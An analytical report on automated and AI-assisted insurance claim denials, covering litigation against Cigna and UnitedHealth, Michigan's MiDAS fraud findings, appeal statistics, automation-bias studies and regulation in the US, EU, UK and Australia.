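ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) repeats the figures, which come from internal documents. At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total on 300,000 refusals. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are right, the doctors were approving the software's output in bulk.

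Cigna calls the article misleading. It says PxDx is an industry-standard check on common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, the review happens only after the patient has received care, and most patients pay nothing extra after a denial. In Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company adds that only a small subset of services goes through the check. It also says PxDx isn't AI, and its formal answer to the lawsuit (Cigna, 2025) denies that PxDx is even an "algorithm". Whether PxDx is AI or an algorithm makes little difference to the contract claim, because the plaintiffs say the plan promised them a decision by a medical director.

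Judge Dale Drozd accepted that reading of the plan in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had argued that it met the requirement because its doctors control PxDx. The judge answered that the plan did not let an algorithm decide just because "a medical director pushes the button". This is the clearest judicial statement so far that a nominal human decision may not count as a human decision. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

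The plaintiffs also lost on several points. According to Courthouse News Service, the judge dismissed their claims for wrongly denied benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to those benefits. A flawed process can still reach the decision the contract requires, so a policyholder who wants the benefit has to show that the decision was wrong under the contract. Three of the plaintiffs failed to show that PxDx had affected them, because a Cigna medical officer gave evidence that their claims had never gone through it. A customer may have no way of knowing from a denial letter whether software was involved.

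In August 2026 Cigna and the plaintiffs filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposing that the plaintiffs seek class certification on 29 October. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were sharing witness interviews with a second PxDx class action in Connecticut.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Outside health insurance, the most useful figures come from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in October 2013. When a claimant's report differed from their employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

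In 2017 the agency published a review of 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

The error rate with staff involved was about half the rate without them, which suggests that human involvement helped. However, staff may have dealt with different kinds of case, so the comparison isn't a fair test. Even with staff involved, the agency wrongly accused about 10,000 claimants. MiDAS treated a missed deadline as proof of dishonesty, when the most likely explanation was that the claimant had never seen the question. An insurer could easily make the same mistake with a time window.

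For property insurance, the evidence is an unproven allegation. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Illinois in 2022, Black homeowners allege that the insurer's fraud-screening software subjects their claims to more checks and delays than those of white customers. A federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed in 2023. The complaint is mainly about slower handling, which wouldn't appear in a count of denials.

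### How often people appeal and win

In the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter explains that this is the source of the widely quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict. If 10,000 patients had been refused, 20 would have appealed and 18 would have won. The other 9,980 denials might all have been right or all have been wrong.

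Better figures exist for prior authorization, in which a plan decides whether to pay for care before the patient receives it. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that the plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and the plans reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. Potter's figures for 2023 are similar, with 3.2 million denials, about 12% of them appealed, and more than 80% of the appeals successful. These numbers cover all denials, whether or not software played a part.

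Simple arithmetic shows how little a reversal rate reveals. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal and *r* the share of appeals that succeed. Assume that every reversal corrects a mistake and that every denial upheld on appeal was right. The share of all denials that were wrong must then lie between these limits:

**a × r and a × r + (1 − a)**

The lower limit applies if every denial that nobody appealed was right, and the upper limit applies if every one of them was wrong.

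| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |

Narrowing the range requires checking denials that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this in a 2022 report, using a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers made in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests, or roughly one in eight, met Medicare's coverage rules and so were wrongly denied. That is far below the 80% that a reader might infer from appeals, and only slightly above the lower limit in the table. The sample dates from just before naviHealth started work for UnitedHealth, so it gives no error rate for nH Predict.

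People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, a helpful doctor or a large bill, which would explain why appeals succeed so much more often than the sample would predict. Some reversals don't correct a mistake in the original decision. A doctor may send a scan that was missing from the first request, and the insurer may have been right to refuse without it. But the patients least able to appeal are often the sickest, and a wrong denial can leave them without care.

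Reversal rates also vary with the type of insurance, so an insurer can't simply use another market's rate to estimate its own mistakes. Among plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual cover, customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials, according to KFF.

### Why appeals don't fix a systematic fault

Suppose an insurer sells the hospital cash policy to many people, and its program counts the six months for the wellness visit as 180 days. The program wrongly refuses 1,000 claims from people who had the visit a day or two after the 180th day. If 12% of them appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the insurer pays 96 people. The other 904 get nothing, and the program will keep making the same mistake.

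The customers are unlikely to spot the fault themselves. Each sees only one letter saying the visit was late, and many will believe it because a computer seems unlikely to miscount days. Employees who decide appeals might notice, but only if the same few people handle them or someone groups the reversals by reason. If they check the deadline with the same program, they will uphold every refusal.

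Sometimes a pattern of reversed denials is obvious even to people outside the insurers. Gartner reports that among commercial plans regulated by California, independent reviewers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials of Harvoni, a drug for hepatitis C. A rate that high is more likely to result from the insurers' criteria than from unrelated mistakes. Yet each successful appeal gets the drug for only one patient. An insurer could study its reversals and change its criteria for everyone, but an individual appeal doesn't require it to.

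Appeals also can't reveal wrongly approved claims, because claimants don't appeal when they are paid. The models in *InsLogicBench* approved invalid claims more often than they denied valid ones, so an insurer that used them and tracked only appeals would miss the more common error.

### Do people correct a machine's recommendation?

Most published experiments on this question involve clinicians. Like claims handlers, they look at evidence about one person, see a computer's suggestion and have to give their own answer.

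Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

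| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal when the software's suggestion was wrong, though even the experts then went wrong more than half the time. It hardly helped when the suggestion was right, so a claims department that tested its reviewers only on such cases would see little difference between its novices and its experts.

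In the earlier calculation, GPT-5.1 decides 1,000 claims and wrongly denies 63. If reviewers corrected 45.5% of those denials, about 34 would remain. If they corrected only 19.8%, about 51 would. These are rough estimates because the correction rates come from X-ray reading, and claims handlers could do much better or worse.

Insurers often propose to help reviewers by having the software explain its decisions. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of help with 457 American hospital clinicians, who read short case descriptions of patients with breathing failure and identified the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A good model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray it had used.

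The researchers also built models with deliberate biases, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when the models' explanations highlighted areas of the image, even though those areas often had nothing to do with the illness and should have exposed the problem. The 2.2-point difference could easily be chance. The harm from a bad model was much larger than the benefit from a good one. Image highlighting is a crude form of explanation, though, and a written reason that cites a clause and a date would be easier to check.

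A more encouraging result comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. A program gives each report a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined the decisions from that period. Staff changed their decisions after the program was introduced, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. They did not know about the fault, and they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations.

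Having their own evidence probably helped the staff in Allegheny County. They had spoken to the person who made the report and could look up the family's records. They were also making real decisions in their usual job, whereas the clinicians in the experiments worked from prepared material. Claims handlers are in a similar position if they have talked to the claimant and opened the medical file, but not if they see only a generated summary and a recommended refusal. In that case, any error in the summary affects both the recommendation and the material they would use to check it.

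If the reported figures are right, Cigna's doctors had neither the time nor the file they needed to check claims properly. The alleged target at naviHealth would have caused a different problem, because reviewers whose appraisal depends on matching a number may hesitate to disagree with it even when they have plenty of time and evidence.

### Exclusions and deadlines

Nearly all this evidence concerns medical necessity or fraud, so only some of it applies to the clauses in earlier sections. Medical necessity often involves a forecast, such as how many more weeks of care a stroke patient will need. An average for similar patients is relevant to that forecast, even if it is wrong for the individual.

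What usually happens to similar people is a poor guide to whether an exclusion applies. Suppose most police officers who go into hospital with injuries were hurt on duty. A predictive tool like nH Predict would then give the officer whose son bit them on the ankle a high probability of being excluded. But under the contract, the exclusion depends only on whether this injury arose from police work, and the file shows whether it did. A predictive score is the wrong kind of evidence for that decision, however accurate it is on average.

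Human review ought to work better for dates and ages than for medical judgments, because a reviewer can compare a birth certificate with an admission form and be certain of the result. This takes about a minute, not 1.2 seconds, and the reviewer needs to see the documents, not just a message saying "age limit exceeded". The reviewer also needs to know the rule, because a handler who believes that six months means 180 days will miss the same mistake in the program's decision, even after checking it carefully.

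The contract argument against UnitedHealth and Cigna relies on documents promising that medical staff would make decisions. The hospital cash policy contains no such promise, so the argument is harder to apply there. If software refused a claim under that policy, the policyholder would have to show that the refusal was wrong, or that the insurer handled the claim in bad faith or broke a law on human review.

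### What policyholders' lawyers want to see

Policyholders need the insurer's records to prove any of this. In March 2026, the Minnesota court granted the plaintiffs much of what they asked for, in the most detailed ruling so far on what an insurer has to disclose about a claims tool.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The software | How nH Predict works, its design goals and expected benefits, and who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
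| Money | Projected savings on care after hospital, and records on buying naviHealth for that purpose | Its overall value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, the members' names, and government investigations | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

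UnitedHealth must also produce policies and training material going back to January 2017, more than two years before it started using the software. That will let the plaintiffs compare how staff worked before and after. These documents might show whether instructions to staff changed, which the Senate's denial rates can't show.

The court saw no need for the source code because the dispute is about who made the decisions. In a case about a misapplied exclusion, the code could be the most important evidence. Disabled people in Arkansas learned this when they challenged a program that set their hours of home care, a case described in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018). Evidence in the lawsuit showed that the program handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and that the version in use ignored diabetes-related problems. The people affected could tell that their hours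 had fallen but not why, and a nurse reviewing a single case would have had little chance of discovering the errors.

Lawyers for policyholders are now making similar requests in other kinds of insurance. An article in National Law Review argues that the Minnesota ruling applies well beyond health cover and advises asking for AI chat files, policies on AI use and oversight documents in every coverage dispute. The ruling comes from one magistrate judge and doesn't bind other courts, but chat files are a sensible request where an insurer uses an LLM. They would contain the model's instructions, the documents it received and its answer, so a policyholder could check whether those documents included the endorsement or application form that decides the claim.

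In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers at Cohen Ziffer, a firm that represents policyholders, recommend asking for training data. This could help if the insurer trained the model on its own past claims, since the model may have learned to repeat old underpayments. It is less likely to help with a general-purpose LLM, because the insurer doesn't have the training data, and that data would do little to explain a particular refusal.

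The same lawyers suggest that software designed to optimise payouts could support a bad-faith lawsuit. In many American states, a policyholder can sue for bad faith if the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing or underpaying a claim, and can recover more than the benefit. A mistake by a program isn't enough on its own, because a reasonable insurer can make mistakes. Records showing that managers set the software to reach a savings target, or knew about a fault and left it in place, would be much stronger evidence.

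The car insurer Allstate used a program called Colossus to suggest settlement amounts for people injured in accidents, and it could adjust, or "tune", the program's values. In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to end an examination by state regulators, who had found that it didn't tune the program consistently across regions. The settlement concerned how Allstate managed the software and did not determine what any claimant should have received. Tuning can slightly reduce thousands of payments without denying any claims or misreading a clause, so neither appeals nor tests of coverage decisions would detect it.

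In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth also argue that customers paid premiums for a review by medical staff, didn't get it, and so overpaid for their insurance. If this argument succeeds, UnitedHealth could have to compensate even customers whose claims were correctly denied, and no one would have to establish how many denials were wrong. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that it was too late.

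## What do regulators require?

Insurers in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia may use AI to decide claims, but the conditions differ. Some American states require a health professional to make or review denials of medical care. American insurance regulators expect insurers of every kind to govern and document their AI. Data protection law in Europe and Britain lets customers contest fully automated decisions. A policyholder whose claim is denied because of an exclusion or a missed deadline often has less protection than a patient who is denied an operation as medically unnecessary.

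### The NAIC's model bulletin

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) writes model texts but can't make law, so each state decides whether to use them. In December 2023 it adopted a model bulletin on AI, which a state's insurance commissioner can issue to insurers as an official notice. By early April 2026 at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The bulletin applies to every type of insurance that states regulate and covers claims handling, pricing, product design and fraud detection.

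Under the bulletin, existing insurance law applies to an insurer's decisions whether or not it used AI to make them. Those decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". The bulletin also calls for each insurer to keep a written programme for governing its AI, including systems it buys from suppliers. Regulators may ask how the insurer tested a system and what results it produced.

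A bulletin explains the law but doesn't add to it. Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) presents that state's version as a reminder of existing duties. *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI* (Retersdorf, Dubin and Privitera, 2024) explains that Connecticut's version also relies on existing statutes. Lacking a written AI programme therefore doesn't necessarily break the law, but wrongly refusing claims may, even if the insurer has a faultless programme. Connecticut does ask for an annual certification that is not in the NAIC text, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024).

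The most important existing statutes for claims are the states' unfair claims settlement practices acts, many of which follow another NAIC model law. Improper practices under the model include knowingly misrepresenting policy terms, refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation, and not trying in good faith to settle a claim when liability is reasonably clear. An insurer breaks the model law if it does any of these in conscious disregard of the law, or often enough to indicate a general business practice.

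Automation makes the frequency test easier to meet because a program can repeat what would be a single mistake by a handler. If it counts six months as 180 days for 1,000 claimants, that is arguably a practice, even if nobody intended it.

Regulators are split over whether to go further and write a model law on AI, which would bind insurers in any state that enacted it (Hilton, 2025, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*).

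### What examiners ask about claims systems

The NAIC has drafted a questionnaire, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, to help state regulators find out how insurers use AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* says the questionnaire is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Regulators can use all or part of it during an ordinary examination, or send it separately.

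In Version 5.0, released for comment in September 2026, the insurer first reports how many AI systems it uses in each part of its business, including claims and adjudication. It must count generative and agentic models separately from other kinds, and report how many models directly affect consumers, a category that expressly includes those used for claim denials and settlements.

Insurers then describe how they govern these systems. If a system directly affects consumers, they must explain whether a human is involved in its decisions, whether it handles a high volume of transactions, how they find and resolve errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced it. The staffing question is useful because an insurer could promise human review of every denial and then keep too few people to do it.

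The form asks more detailed questions about models that the insurer itself classes as high-risk. It asks whether the model makes a decision, recommends one or only supplies information, when the insurer last tested it, and how the insurer checks it against unfair claims settlement laws. A final part asks what data the models use, such as age, job history, medical information and voice analysis. The form also asks how the model uses each item, which is sensible because a claims system for the hospital cash policy needs age and occupation to apply the exclusions, so listing them proves little.

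The supplement has gaps. Insurers are asked to discuss accuracy, but not to report a false denial rate or the share of appeals that succeed. The NAIC draft also defines an AI model as something that "learns from data". Cigna's PxDx, or a policy translated into Prolog by hand, might still count as an AI system, which the draft defines more broadly. But the questions about direct effects on consumers and high risk mostly concern models, so a hand-written rule that refuses thousands of claims might not receive the closest scrutiny.

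Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing the questionnaire in March 2026, in a pilot planned to run through September. Some added it to an examination they had already scheduled, and others sent it separately. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was widening the pilot's scope.

Trade groups heavily criticised the project before it started (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). In a joint letter, eight of them (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC and RAA) asked the NAIC to publish another draft. ACLI (2025), the life insurers' association, separately asked for a streamlined form that protected confidential information. The current draft addresses some of these concerns. It provides for confidentiality under state law, lets insurers reuse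 answers they have already given, and states that it is not meant to create new requirements for AI programmes.

Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates for Less Regulation of AI by States* reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of health insurers, argued for narrower questions because some answers might breach confidentiality agreements with AI suppliers. This is a real problem for insurers that have already signed such agreements. But if regulators accepted the objection in full, an insurer could avoid scrutiny of its claims software by buying it instead of building it.

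The NAIC planned a second round of comments in October and a vote on version 7.0 at its autumn meeting, which *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) lists for 14–17 November in Dallas. This timetable doesn't show the result of the vote, so an insurer should confirm the supplement's status before treating any version as final.

### State laws on denying care

Health insurance is the only area where many legislatures have written binding rules on AI. Digital Health Insights, citing KFF, counted nine states with laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026.

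The laws differ, but most commonly they require a person to make the denial. In Illinois, only a "clinical peer" can refuse care as medically unnecessary, and an automated process can't be the only basis for the refusal. Alabama requires AI used in prior authorization to take account of the patient's history and circumstances. California requires insurers to assess and revise their tools periodically, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect a reviewer's automated system at any time.

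Several laws passed in 2026 extend this approach. The table combines details from RISE's *AI health insurance laws* and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*.

| State and bill | Takes effect | Main rule on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and AI can't be the sole means of denying, delaying or changing it |
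| Indiana, HB 1271 | 1 July 2026 | AI can't be the sole basis for downcoding a claim without a health professional's review |
| Iowa, HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | AI may make the initial review, but can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on medical necessity |
| Utah, SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | Insurers must disclose their use of AI and publish denial statistics, and a denial must rest on a reviewer's independent medical judgment |

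Downcoding means paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Indiana's rule matters because a law that covers only outright refusals still lets insurers automate underpayment.

Laws that forbid AI as the "sole basis" for a denial leave unclear how much a human reviewer must do. A doctor who approves a batch of denials in a few seconds has arguably supplied another basis for each one. Washington's law is harder to satisfy this way. According to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, the reviewer must evaluate each patient's clinical history, the provider's recommendation and the individual circumstances.

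These laws may not cover the clauses that matter most in the hospital cash policy. KFF notes that almost all of them concern utilization review, which usually means deciding whether a patient needs a treatment. They don't necessarily cover refusals made because the plan excludes that kind of care. If a health insurer's software decides that a police officer doesn't need surgery, a clinician may have to review the decision, but possibly nobody has to review a decision that an exclusion for police work applies. Most models in the study by Kant and colleagues misapplied that kind of exclusion.

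State laws also do not apply to many people's insurance. Most Americans insured through an employer belong to self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims. ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, generally exempts these plans from state insurance law, and KFF expects it to override state AI rules on claims too. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the government has not explained what that means when software reviews the claim.

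Public programmes have their own rules. In Medicare Advantage, a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity, and a plan can't rely on an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances. For Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, federal rules require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make denials but don't mention AI. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on the programme, recommends guidance confirming that this requirement applies when an automated system proposes denying care or approving less than the doctor requested.

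### Rules that reach other kinds of insurance

The model bulletin and the unfair claims acts apply to car, home and travel insurance, but neither requires a person to make the decision to deny a claim. A more specific Colorado statute, passed in 2021, forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate against protected groups. Its definition of an insurance practice expressly includes claims management. The statute would be relevant to allegations like those against State Farm, but it doesn't help a customer whose claim an algorithm misreads for reasons unrelated to race, sex or another protected characteristic.

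A broader Florida bill in 2025 would have required a qualified human professional to make every decision to deny all or part of a claim, but it failed. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, a body of state lawmakers, then based a model act on it. In reply, ACLI, AHIP, APCIA and NAMIC (2025), which represent most of the American insurance industry, emphasised that AI lowers costs and improves efficiency. That is true of paying small claims quickly, but it doesn't explain why AI should also deny claims without a person deciding.

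Connecticut's latest proposal would require insurers to keep testing AI systems already in use and to have a way to halt unauthorized AI actions, according to a 4 December report (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). This would go beyond the annual certification in the state's 2024 bulletin.

Continued testing makes sense because a model can change without the insurer doing anything. GPT-5.4's results on the construction policy improved within a month, although the model's name and the prompt stayed the same. The next change might make results worse, and a test before launch would not detect it.

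The power to halt a system matters most for agentic AI, which can send letters and payments itself. Imsirovic told the NAIC working group that an insurer using such a system should be able to show tested permissions, a log of actions, a kill switch and a way to return to a safe state. Halting a system prevents further wrong denials, but someone still has to reopen the claims it has already denied, which the insurer can find only if it kept the log.

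### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that seeks to restrict state regulation of AI and sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws. In a later legislative framework, the administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws. States could still enforce general consumer protection laws under the framework, but KFF considers it unclear which rules on claims would survive.

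*US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would bar states from regulating the development of AI. A state rule about who may deny a claim might fall outside such a ban, because it regulates an insurer's conduct rather than the development of a model. A state rule about how developers test a model could be more vulnerable. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that Congress had stalled by mid-June while states were passing more AI laws.

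The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 also gives state insurance laws unusual protection, because a federal statute generally doesn't override state laws regulating the business of insurance unless it specifically relates to insurance. A general AI statute that never mentions insurers would therefore invite litigation. An executive order is even weaker, because a president can't repeal a state statute. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* nevertheless argues that the order threatens enforcement and pushes states towards weaker laws that insurers can more easily evade.

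The state laws should have little effect on some insurers if those insurers' own statements are accurate. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told members of Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News. But Cigna also maintains that PxDx isn't AI, so how each law defines AI could matter more than the ban.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover claim decisions?

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 5(c) covers systems intended for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance, but doesn't mention claims.

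Most claim decisions fall outside point 5(c), on the ordinary meaning of its words. An insurer assesses risk and sets a price when it sells or renews a policy, but when it decides a claim, it applies terms that both sides have already agreed. A system that decides whether a hospital cash policy covers a broken leg is therefore probably not high-risk, although the system that set the policyholder's premium probably is. Car, home and travel insurance are outside point 5(c) entirely.

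Some claims systems could still be on the list for other reasons. If an insurer used the same health insurance model to assess claims and set renewal prices, the pricing use would bring the model within point 5(c). Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to decide eligibility for essential public benefits, including health care, so it might apply to a body that runs a public health scheme. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which could include software that infers nervousness from a claimant's voice.

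Claimants' protections under the AI Act depend on whether a system is classified as high-risk. Staff who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override it and must stay aware of automation bias. A person significantly affected by a decision based on most kinds of listed high-risk system can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. The AI Act gives an ordinary claimant neither protection. Customers must still be told that a claims chatbot is a machine, unless this is obvious.

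Under the Act's recitals, systems that only follow rules written by people don't count as AI, so a hand-coded version of the hospital cash policy would normally fall outside the Act.

The high-risk duties for systems in Annex III were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay affects insurers' pricing systems but makes little difference to claims systems that were never in Annex III.

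### EIOPA's opinion

In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion to national supervisors on how existing insurance legislation applies to these unlisted systems, which the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. Insurers should first assess how much harm a system could do, then match their controls to the risk. The controls include good data, records, explanations, human oversight and a way for customers to seek redress.

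The opinion creates no new legal duties, and supervisors decide how to apply it. Its approach is similar to the American bulletin's, as Imsirovic pointed out to the NAIC working group. An insurer could justify lighter controls for paying small food spoilage claims than for refusing a disability benefit. But it might judge how serious a refusal is only by the amount of money involved, even though a few hundred euros can matter a great deal to a patient who has just lost a month's wages.

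### Europe's limits on solely automated decisions

The strongest European protection for claimants comes from data protection law, which applies whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have a legal effect on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A refusal to pay under a contract probably meets this test, although an insurer might dispute that for a very small claim.

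The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person gives explicit consent. When an insurer relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

The rules are stricter for health data, which almost any claim under the hospital cash policy would involve. Even if the decision is necessary for a contract, the insurer needs explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains suitable safeguards. Consent must also be freely given, so an insurer that refused to look at claims without it would struggle to show that the consent was valid.

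Germany makes an exception for insurers in section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act. An insurer may decide a claim automatically if it grants what the customer asked for. It may also automatically refuse part or all of certain medical bills by applying binding fee rules, but it must then tell the customer about the right to human intervention and to contest the result. The added protection for refusals makes sense because wrongly refusing a claim usually harms the customer more than wrongly paying it. The exception also covers decisions that use health data.

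These protections apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case, decided in December 2023, a German credit agency had calculated a person's credit score, and a bank then refused that person a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier whose software recommends refusing a claim, if the insurer's staff nearly always follow the recommendation.

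The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result about human review in 2023. Uber had barred several drivers from its app after its software flagged them for fraud, and argued that employees had been involved in the decisions. The court found the employees' involvement little more than symbolic. A claims department could face the same finding if its reviewers can't see the file or never disagree with the system.

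In February 2025 the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person subject to such a decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach its result. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court said that sending the customer an algorithm would not be enough, but that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

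That kind of explanation suits time windows particularly well. An insurer might write that the hospital cash policy would have paid if the wellness visit had taken place two days earlier. The customer could then count the months and discover that the visit was in time. A useful explanation is harder to write for an exclusion that covers anything "arising indirectly out of" police work.

Trade secrets don't automatically defeat the request. If the company objects, a data protection authority or court must weigh its interests against the customer's.

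### The United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British insurers treat customers, applies the same claims rules whatever technology an insurer uses. An insurer must handle claims promptly and fairly, help policyholders make them, and not reject them unreasonably. Rejecting a consumer's claim because of a breached condition is generally unreasonable if the breach is unconnected to the circumstances of the claim. An insurer could therefore break the rules if its program refused a claim for a broken leg because the policyholder had breached the wellness condition, even if the program applied that condition correctly.

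A private customer can sue an insurer for breaking these rules, or complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to monitor the results their customers get, but customers can't sue directly under it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's version of the European restrictions on automated decisions, and the main changes took effect in February 2026. An insurer can now automate significant decisions without showing that the customer consented, that the decision is necessary for a contract or that the law authorises it, provided it doesn't use health data or other sensitive information. It must tell customers about the decisions and let them put their case, have a person intervene and contest the result.

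The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". That is clearer than the European wording about token review, but courts must still decide how much time or information a reviewer needs for their involvement to be meaningful.

Even stricter conditions apply to health data. A car insurer could automatically refuse a claim for a scratched door and offer a review afterwards. To automatically refuse a claim for pneumonia, an insurer would need the patient's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest and a decision that is either necessary for the contract or authorised by law. British law recognises administering insurance claims as a purpose that can meet the public interest test, so insurers may not always need consent.

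The FCA has chosen not to write separate rules for AI because it considers its existing rules adequate. In January 2026 it opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services in the longer term. The same month, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened, and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. The committee's position is reasonable for claims, because a firm can accept that it must be fair and still not know whether a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a refusal makes the process fair.

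### Australia and the international supervisors

Since 2022, Australian law has treated claims handling as a financial service, which insurers must provide "efficiently, honestly and fairly". The corporate regulator, ASIC, reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, insurers and other licensed firms in *Beware the gap* (2024). Nearly half of the firms had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. Insurers without such a policy must still handle claims fairly, but they may not notice when they fail to.

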